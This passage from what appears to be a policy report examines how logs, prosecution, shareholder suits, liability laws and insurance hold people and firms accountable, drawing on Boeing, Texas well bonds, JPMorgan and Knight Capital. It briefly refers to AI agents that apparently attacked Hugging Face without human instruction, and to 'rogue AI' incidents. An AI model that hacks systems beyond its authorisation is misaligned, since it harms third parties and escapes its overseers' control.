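Prosecutors can obtain almost any record, but they have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes also require proof of what someone knew or intended. American federal law generally holds a company responsible for a crime an employee commits at work if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The director's knowledge therefore also counts against the company.

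The director's logged override would be excellent evidence. Under the Clean Water Act, someone who knowingly breaches a discharge permit can go to prison for up to three years. Courts have mostly required proof that defendants knew what they were discharging, not that they knew it was illegal. The logged forecast would help to prove the director's knowledge. Negligent discharge is also a crime, with a shorter maximum sentence, so prosecutors could charge him with that if they couldn't prove he acted knowingly. Even so, the EPA reported only 121 people and companies charged with environmental crimes across the United States in the year to September 2024.

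The trader's override would prove much less. Losing a bank's money is not a crime in itself. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a log entry recording that the trader ignored a warning does not show that he had one.

The log might help the defence when an AI system acts on its own. The main American law against hacking generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. If the messages among OpenAI's agents during the attack on Hugging Face contain no human instruction to carry it out, they support the argument that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

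American prosecutors often settle with companies instead of going to trial. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but suspend it while the company pays money and makes reforms. They drop the charge if the company keeps its promises. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge as long as the company complies.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division encourages companies to report their own crimes. Under rules it revised in May 2025, a company that does so promptly, cooperates fully and corrects the problem will not be prosecuted, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. It must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. This policy makes logs more useful in one respect, because a company that knows prosecutors could use its records to convict it has a strong reason to confess early. But the policy may also keep the best-documented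 offences out of court.

### Injured claimants

Anglers or a drinking-water company could sue the chemical firm for their own losses. They would normally obtain the log through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Before that stage, they need enough information to file a plausible claim. If they win, the money goes to those who were harmed, unlike money from a shareholder settlement or most fines.

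### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators, shareholders and prosecutors all acted against Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. The case is a useful test because 346 people died and the evidence against the company became unusually strong. However, the cause was conventional software rather than AI, and nobody dismissed a clear on-screen warning.

The 737 MAX had a new program called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without input from the pilots if a single sensor indicated that the plane might stall. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots about MCAS. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people aboard died. Just over four months later, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS by then but could not regain control,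 according to Fortune (2024).

The FAA could have grounded the plane after the first crash, but it issued instructions for pilots instead. That December, its own analysts estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency did not ground the planes until three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

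The grounding began within days of the second crash and lasted 20 months in the United States, until Boeing had made MCAS less powerful and connected it to a second sensor. It protected later passengers but came too late for the people on the Ethiopian flight, even though the FAA had held a written estimate of the danger, and the power to act on it, for three months.

The regulator also lacked part of the record. In messages from 2016, a senior Boeing pilot told a colleague that he had unknowingly misled regulators about MCAS. Boeing gave these messages to prosecutors at the Justice Department months before it gave them to the FAA, the agency that could ground the plane. The FAA received them only in October 2019.

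#### The shareholder settlement

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors and officers over the billions of dollars the crashes had cost the company. They first used section 220 to obtain internal records. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action Demonstrates Impact* (2022) credits those records with making their *Caremark* claim possible. No board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The complaint also alleged that the audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding.

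In September 2021, Zurn let the shareholders pursue claims against the directors on both *Caremark* grounds but dismissed the claims against the officers. The 2025 changes to Delaware law might not have prevented this result, because much of the case rested on what the committee charters and board papers left out.

The two sides settled for $237.5 million, none of which went to the victims' families, and the court approved the deal in February 2022. The settlement recovered about 1 per cent of what the crashes had cost Boeing, which was about $22.5 billion according to *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022). Carrier Management (2021) reports that insurers were to pay the money to Boeing, less up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, and that the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

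Boeing also agreed to keep the posts of chairman and chief executive separate, create an ombudsperson for employees who certify aircraft, and publish annual safety reports. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, the board also had to include at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. These changes could help prevent a later accident, which a payment from insurers is unlikely to do.

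They did not fix every problem at the company. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died. Boeing could find no record of who had done the work.

#### The criminal case

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. They did not charge it with causing the deaths. The same day, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay $2.5 billion and reform itself over three years. Most of the money was compensation. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million.

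The only person to stand trial was a former technical pilot. He argued that the company had made him a scapegoat for its wider failures, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No senior executive faced charges.

The agreement had two days left when the panel came off the Alaska Airlines plane. The Justice Department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that prosecutors concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken its promise to set up a proper programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor to check on its reforms.

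In May 2025, prosecutors gave up on convicting Boeing and negotiated a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion. Under the terms set out in the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025), Boeing would admit to the conspiracy, pay another $243.6 million in fines, give $444.5 million to the victims' families and spend the remaining $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. It would also hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. Prosecutors justified the agreement by citing Boeing's progress and the FAA inspectors now working in its factories, both factors that departmental policy requires them to consider.

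In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, O'Connor agreed with some of the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He called the prosecutors' argument that they might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. But a judge may not refuse to dismiss a case merely because he disagrees with the prosecutors, so he granted their request in November 2025.

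Some families appealed. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly and that it had no jurisdiction to review the decision to drop the case (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the court refused to rehear the appeal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

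Even a signed confession, which is stronger evidence than any logged override, did not lead to a trial. Better records can make a conviction easier, but prosecutors may still choose not to seek one. The prosecutors had reasons to settle besides the risk of losing. Relatives of more than 110 victims supported the agreement, supported a settlement in general, or did not oppose the deal. One man wrote that his grief returned every time a court discussed the case.

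Most families pursued compensation separately. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and the families who were suing gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing settled most of these lawsuits. In November 2025 a Chicago jury reached the first verdict, awarding about $28 million to the family of a United Nations consultant who had died on the flight.

### Who answers for what an AI system does

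Lawmakers have begun to deal with the responsibility gap that can arise when an AI system acts by itself.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops a defendant in a civil lawsuit from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else, so the law does not by itself make anyone liable. It would hardly affect the plant director, who could not blame a system he had overridden.

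The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. These rules give firms a reason to keep good logs and disclose them.

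But the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, purely financial losses, and damage to nature that nobody owns.

The directive would help little in either of the main examples. The bank is not an individual, and its loss is purely financial. The wild fish belong to nobody, a commercial fishery's equipment is professional property, and its lost income is a financial loss. The AI system also gave sound advice in both examples, so it was not defective. National law may still allow claims for such losses, and a separate EU directive from 2004 can require operators of certain hazardous activities to prevent or repair serious environmental damage.

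The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the directive could have helped people claim for some losses that product liability excludes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. People with purely financial or ecological claims must therefore rely on each member state's ordinary rules.

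#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the federal hacking law to people who operate or develop AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

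This would change what a prosecutor needs from the record. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the prosecutor would not need to find a person who intended it. Test results showing that the model could break into computers might be enough to prove that the developer knew of the danger, and the dispute would then be about the developer's safeguards. Ramakrishnan's worry about firms that avoid testing applies here, although the phrase "had reason to know" limits how much a firm gains by avoiding tests.

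The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to block operators or developers that commit hacking offences, or attempt or conspire to do so. The bill, which its sponsors present mainly as a liability law, therefore includes a power to stop such conduct.

Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Its prospects are uncertain. Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents the day before the announcement. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. President Trump said in mid-September that existing powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*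 (2026).

Other proposals would help private claimants. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A House Democrat released a draft with a similar aim on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

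#### Contracts that move the risk to customers

Developers can pass some of their liability to business customers by contract. Dickinson Wright describes new commercial terms from a large AI provider that make the customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If the chemical firm had accepted such terms and the system had opened the valves by itself, the firm would probably bear the cost even if the developer had made the error.

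Such a contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it, so anglers who never accepted the terms could still sue the developer, and a prosecutor could still charge it. But the contract can also require the customer to reimburse the developer for payments to outsiders, as far as the law allows. The developer would then have less reason to make its system safer, and a small customer might owe more than it can pay.

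The customer may also have little evidence to contest the bill. It has its own log of what the system did, but the developer holds the test results that might show the developer already knew about the fault. A customer that negotiates only over price may discover after an accident that it has accepted responsibility for the system without any right to see those results.

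## Whether the prospect of penalties changes decisions

Slow and uncertain penalties can still prevent harm if people fear them enough beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested whether people override AI warnings less often when their overrides are logged. The closest evidence comes from street crime, factory pollution, oil wells and police cameras.

### Getting caught and being punished

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

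David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether more severe penalties deter crime, using arrest records from Florida, where offenders face much longer sentences once they turn 18. If longer sentences deterred these young people, offending should have dropped sharply at their eighteenth birthdays. It fell by about 2 per cent, which could have been chance. However, some of the young people may not have known how much the penalties had changed.

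Very severe penalties may have more effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life in prison for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had stood trial for two such crimes but had only one serious conviction. The group with two serious convictions had an arrest rate 17 to 20 per cent lower, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

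Some evidence on the certainty of punishment comes from policing. In Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose 110 high-crime places and sent extra patrols to a random half of them. Those places had 6 to 13 per cent fewer calls to the police about crime than the other half. Some of the crime may have moved elsewhere.

Nagin's conclusion supports logging less than it may appear to, because his evidence concerns the chance of getting caught. He found little research on whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest deters anyone. Becker's deterrence formula combines these two chances into a single probability of conviction. If the regulator notices 30 per cent of illegal discharges and wins a conviction in 40 per cent of those cases, the overall chance of conviction is 12 per cent. A log that raises the conviction rate to 90 per cent lifts the overall chance to 27 per cent,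 but the plant director can still expect that nobody will notice. Sending the regulator a message after every override would make detection more likely, and there is better evidence that a higher chance of detection deters people.

### Inspections and fines

*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled several dozen studies. Laws and punishments alone had small or inconsistent effects, although companies might respond more to penalties than teenagers do, since they have lawyers and accountants to work out the odds. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and advice, reduced offending more consistently.

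The studies behind this result vary in quality. Few were experiments, and in some, people said what they would do in a hypothetical case. "Corporate crime" also covers very different conduct, from price-fixing to unsafe workplaces. When a combination worked, researchers usually could not tell which part was responsible.

The results for pollution are more encouraging. Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack reviewed them in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011) and found that inspections and fines substantially reduced violations at the plants targeted and at others nearby. In a study of American pulp and paper mills, Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi estimated that an inspection cut a mill's discharges by about 20 per cent.

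Shimshack and Michael Ward also studied paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. A fine can therefore deter firms that never paid it, and studying only the fined firm would miss this. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

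Both studies relied largely on mills' own reports of their pollution. Regulators also choose where to inspect and whom to fine, so other changes in a state could explain part of the result.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided the second problem. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator, which inspected a randomly chosen half of 960 plants twice as often as before. The inspectors recorded more violations, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator reserved its costly penalties, such as closing a plant, for the most extreme polluters, and most of the newly discovered offenders were not in that group.

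An earlier trial by the same team tested the effect of more accurate records. Plants in Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear closure, so accurate records changed conduct mostly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

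### American parent companies after 1998

A change in American law let researchers see what happens when firms become less exposed to liability. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the EPA can make those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the EPA may try to recover the money from its parent company.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others required much more, such as fraud or abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. It held that a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself or if ordinary company law allowed a court to disregard the separation between the two firms. The ruling gave parents in about half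 the country more protection and changed little for those elsewhere.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The study measured pollution put into the ground, because Superfund clean-ups focus on it, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

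After the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The rise was about 17 per cent at plants with publicly traded parents. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, which makes it less likely that some other event in those states caused the change.

The plants did not produce more or hire more workers, but they became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to modify equipment or processes to reduce pollution. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as the judgment-proof problem predicts, and in groups whose parents already had environmental liabilities or were near financial distress.

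The plants reported their own emissions, although they could face penalties for false reports. Nearly 85 per cent of the observations showed no ground pollution, which makes an average percentage hard to interpret, but Akey and Appel found a similar increase when they looked only at plants that were already polluting the ground in 1997. The legal change varied only between eleven court regions, a small number for judging whether a difference is due to chance, but the result held when they left out each region in turn.

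The study shows that companies respond to the prospect of liability costs they may not have to pay for decades. The response was modest, partly because other hazardous waste rules still applied to every plant. Because liability operated alongside those rules, the study cannot show how much the plants would have polluted under liability alone.

Some firms may organise themselves to reduce their exposure to penalties. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 per cent higher toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies might have put dirtier plants in separate subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons.

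### Texas oil and gas producers after 2001

Texas made oil and gas producers more exposed to liability. An unplugged well can contaminate groundwater, and thousands of small producers could go bankrupt instead of paying to seal their wells. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015) reports that the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on the industry in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had gone out of business with no assets.

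The state had required some producers to have a bond since 1991. Under a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a fixed sum, if the producer leaves environmental costs unpaid. But firms with a clean record could pay a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee" instead, and firms chose the fee at 76 per cent of licence renewals. A law passed in June 2001 ended this option.

A firm with up to ten wells could cover them with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 per cent of that sum a year, but could charge more than 15 per cent if a firm had weak finances or a poor safety record. The bond would cost $500 a year at 2 per cent and $3,750 at 15 per cent. Insurers could also demand collateral from risky firms. The bond turned a distant clean-up bill into an annual expense, which was larger for firms that were more likely to leave their wells without cleaning them up.

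Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effect using records of the state's oil and gas producers. Each firm had to have a bond when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates fell throughout the year for reasons unrelated to safety, so he could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one. The table gives the main estimates from the paper's online appendix.

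| Outcome | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 per cent | Firms renewing before and after the rule took effect |
| Output of the smallest 80 per cent of firms | Down about 5 per cent | Bonded and unbonded firms in the same month |
| Abandoned wells per lease among departing firms | Down 65 per cent | Before and after |
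| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 23 per cent | Before and after |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69 per cent | Before and after |

The first two results are more reliable because they use the staggered renewal dates. The environmental results compare Texas with itself at an earlier time, so other changes, such as better technology, could account for part of them. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank from 69 to 51 per cent. He also checked the other rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

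*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones. This fits the theory, because large firms could already pay for the damage they caused. The bond made managers more careful, but part of the improvement came from the worst operators leaving the market. A firm without an insurer could keep its licence only by depositing its own assets with the state or, until 2004, by paying an annual fee of 12.5 per cent of the bond. A firm that could afford neither had to stop operating, so the rule also worked as an ex ante control.

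The bonds were too small to solve the problem. They covered only one-sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025) reports that the state still had roughly 8,300 wells with no owner able to plug them, and that taxpayers spent $34 million in 2024 to seal just over 1,000.

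Larger companies can also sell old wells to firms that will never pay to plug them. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states between 1992 and 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research summarizes their findings in *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar wells that had not changed hands. Wells sold to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged.

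Owners may also make these sales for reasons other than avoiding liability, since a small firm with lower costs can sometimes keep an old well operating for longer. Owners sell their least valuable wells most often, which could also explain some of the difference. But a record that correctly names the current owner would be of little use to the state if that owner has no money.

### Whether being recorded is enough

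Bonds and fines change what a decision costs. A log might also restrain people simply because they know someone could later see what they did. Police body cameras are a direct test of this because they record officers without giving anyone a new power to stop them.

An early trial of police body cameras in Rialto, California, seemed to show a large effect. For a year from 2012, Barak Ariel, William Farrar and Alex Sutherland randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without them. Complaints also fell steeply from the previous year. But the numbers were small, and the same officers worked both kinds of shift, so habits learned on camera may have carried over. A later trial in Las Vegas with about 400 officers also found fewer complaints and less use of force among officers with cameras.

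In the largest of these trials, by contrast, cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force and on complaints. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned the cameras among 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and reported the results in *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019).

The trial could have missed a real effect because officers with and without cameras often went to the same incidents, so cameras sometimes recorded the comparison group too. Washington's police had also gone through years of reform and outside supervision, which may have left less misconduct to deter. Even so, the trial was far larger than the one in Rialto. A 2020 review by Cynthia Lum and colleagues, covering 30 studies, likewise found no consistent effect on use of force, though complaints tended to fall. Complaints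 may have fallen because officers behaved better, or because people were less willing to make a complaint they knew a video could contradict.

The effect of body cameras on police use of force may depend on whether officers can choose when to record. Ariel and colleagues compared several trials in 2016 and found that force fell by 37 per cent where officers followed the rules on when to record, but rose by 71 per cent where they decided for themselves. They made this comparison after the trials, and the officers who ignored the rules may have differed in other ways. A manager who gives instructions by phone to keep them out of the log has similar discretion over what is recorded.

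### From police officers to executives

Logging might deter the plant director more than cameras deterred officers in Washington. The director has time to read the forecast and type a reason, so he can think about the consequences. An officer may have only a second or two to decide whether to use force, and is often frightened. The log also flags the director's override, whereas a supervisor may have to search hours of video to find an officer's bad decision.

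But people who have time to calculate may also conclude that breaking the rules is worthwhile. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case* (2017), Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied the chemical company DuPont's release of a toxic substance used to make Teflon. Lawsuits later exposed internal documents showing that managers had known about the danger and considered ways to reduce the pollution. The pollution eventually cost DuPont about $1 billion, but Shapira and Zingales concluded that it had been a rational choice for the company, given the chance of detection and the long delay before it had to pay.

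DuPont is a single case, and it became known because the pollution was discovered. Still, it suggests that written evidence of what managers knew is not enough to restrain them. The documents existed for years while the company controlled who could read them.

Executives may respond more strongly when their own money is at risk. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could be personally liable for some of their bank's losses. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the change. Banks whose managers married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed. The bankers did not choose the laws, although they did choose when to marry. Modern executives usually have insurance and a company that pays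 their legal costs, so the threat of a lawsuit may affect them less.

### Insurance against cyberattacks

Weil hopes that insurers will make AI companies more careful, as they did with Texan drillers. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think cyberattack insurance is a better comparison. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that more than two decades of it did little to reduce the risk.

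Insurers lacked data because companies had to report few attacks other than leaks of personal information. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and competition discouraged more intrusive checks. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry. Spending more on security did not necessarily lower a company's premium, so the insurance gave it little reason to spend more.

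Liability sometimes made the records worse. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after a cyberattack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims might use that information in court. Insurers then could not learn from their own claims which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers may help customers limit their liability without making their systems safer. They expect similar problems with many AI risks, but think insurers could manage well where accidents are visible and frequent, as with self-driving cars.

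Schwarcz and Wolff base their argument on how the cyber insurance market developed and do not estimate how many attacks there would have been without insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable to insurers, and credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard in the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require such measures, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which ones work best.

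Texas differed from AI in two ways that favoured insurers. Insurers there knew how many wells a firm had and how deep they were, and a firm they turned away had to put up its own money to keep its licence. An AI company that insurers turn away today can often carry on uninsured. CSIS argues that many American businesses are effectively prohibited from activities they cannot insure. That may be true of a cautious firm deciding whether to use AI, but it is less likely for a developer whose investors accept large risks.

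### Whether liability has changed AI companies' conduct

Some AI companies have changed their products after being sued. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls within days and launched them the following month. In October 2025, Character.AI, which several families had sued, said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

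The timing suggests that lawsuits had some influence, but the companies were under other pressures too. Character.AI referred to news reports and questions from regulators, and American senators were proposing to ban such chatbots for children. There is no comparison group of similar companies that were not sued. The changes also came after teenagers had died, so at best they show companies correcting a product once a harm has become public, not that the prospect of a lawsuit had made them careful beforehand.

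The penalties in new AI laws may be too small to add much deterrence. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps the financial penalty at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If damage exceeded $1 billion, even a developer certain to be penalized would owe less than a thousandth of that amount. Schwarcz and Wolff still support the law because its reports could give regulators and insurers the data they lack.

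### When deterrence has worked

The paper mills had good reason to take fines seriously. Inspectors visited them regularly, the mills had to report their own discharges, and when one was fined, the others saw what could happen to them. The chemical firm would be in a similar position if it had enough money to pay a fine and the regulator received a record of every override within days and regularly acted on the unjustified ones. If the log stayed on the firm's own servers until someone found dead fish, the firm's position would be closer to DuPont's.

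The penalty also has to affect whoever makes the choice. A fine paid by the firm may not deter a director who expects to lose his job if the tanks overflow. The trader at the bank is easier to deter in this respect, since his employer suffers the loss, checks his positions daily and can dismiss him. Fear of a penalty can make someone check an order more carefully, but it cannot affect a choice he does not know he is making, so it would not have prevented the Citigroup error, where the trader did not realise what he was doing.

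Developers of advanced AI meet these conditions less well. They often decide whether outsiders hear about an incident, and a catastrophe could cost more than they own. Stronger reporting rules could help with the first problem but not the second.

Even the successful penalties left a good deal of harm. After the bond rule, drillers in Texas still committed about three-quarters as many water violations as before. A reduction of that size is worth having when each violation does limited, repairable damage, but it offers much less protection when a single violation could permanently destroy a fishery.

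## Whether the harm can be undone: cases from finance and the environment

When deterrence fails, accountability after the fact can replace the power to stop a decision only if somebody can repair the damage. Three disasters show how much repair is possible: JPMorgan's trading losses and Knight Capital's software failure, both in 2012, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. None involved an AI adviser, although Knight's software sent orders by itself. In each case there were warnings, people with the authority to intervene, and a detailed record for investigators.

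### JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. A small team in London traded them for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders called one member of the team, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

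This is the closest of the three cases to an AI risk system whose warnings people can override. Software measured the portfolio's risk and reported each breach of a limit, but a breach did not block the next trade. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, the London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Early that year, one of the bank's models predicted that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly its eventual loss. A US Senate subcommittee investigation found that a senior risk officer had dismissed the model's figures as "garbage".

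The portfolio pushed the whole bank past its limit on "value at risk", an estimate of the most it should lose on all but the worst days. Executives could have stopped the trading, but in January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit instead. Within days the bank also adopted a new model that halved the investment office's measured risk, so the breach ended without any sales. The bank later found spreadsheet errors in the new model and went back to the old one.

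Meanwhile, the portfolio tripled in size in three months. Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, but by then they could not sell their positions quickly without heavy losses.

The bank had emails, recorded phone calls and breach reports, and it also sent the breach reports to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulator did not act on them. Its officials told a Senate hearing that they had been more focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier, according to Mother Jones. The regulator's information about the losses was less accurate, because managers had pressed the traders to understate them by some $660 million over several months.

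American and British regulators fined the bank $920 million in September 2013, sixteen months after it disclosed the losses. The American derivatives regulator added $100 million a month later. Drew resigned and gave up about two years' pay, and the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012.

Prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding the losses, but a Spanish court refused to extradite one and the other stayed in France. In 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges because they no longer believed they could rely on Iksil, their main witness.

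JPMorgan could afford the loss. It still earned $21.3 billion in 2012, a record for the bank at the time, and its depositors lost nothing. Much of the loss was a transfer to hedge funds and others on the opposite side of the trades. The shareholders bore the loss and then the fines. In 2015 the bank agreed to pay $150 million to investors who said it had misled them, but that money also came out of the company, so most of the accountability measures took more money from people who had already lost some.

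### Knight Capital and the market access rule

JPMorgan had set its own risk limits and could change them. Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had a legal duty to block certain orders before they reached an exchange.

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, brokers with direct market access must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. Brokers choose their own limits, but their systems should block orders that exceed them, not just issue a warning.

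On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital introduced new code for handling small investors' orders. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and on that server the new orders activated an old function that Knight no longer used. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that Knight had moved the code that counted them in 2005, so the function kept sending orders. The system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

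Knight's software sent 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but Investment Executive reports that the firm failed to act on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them.

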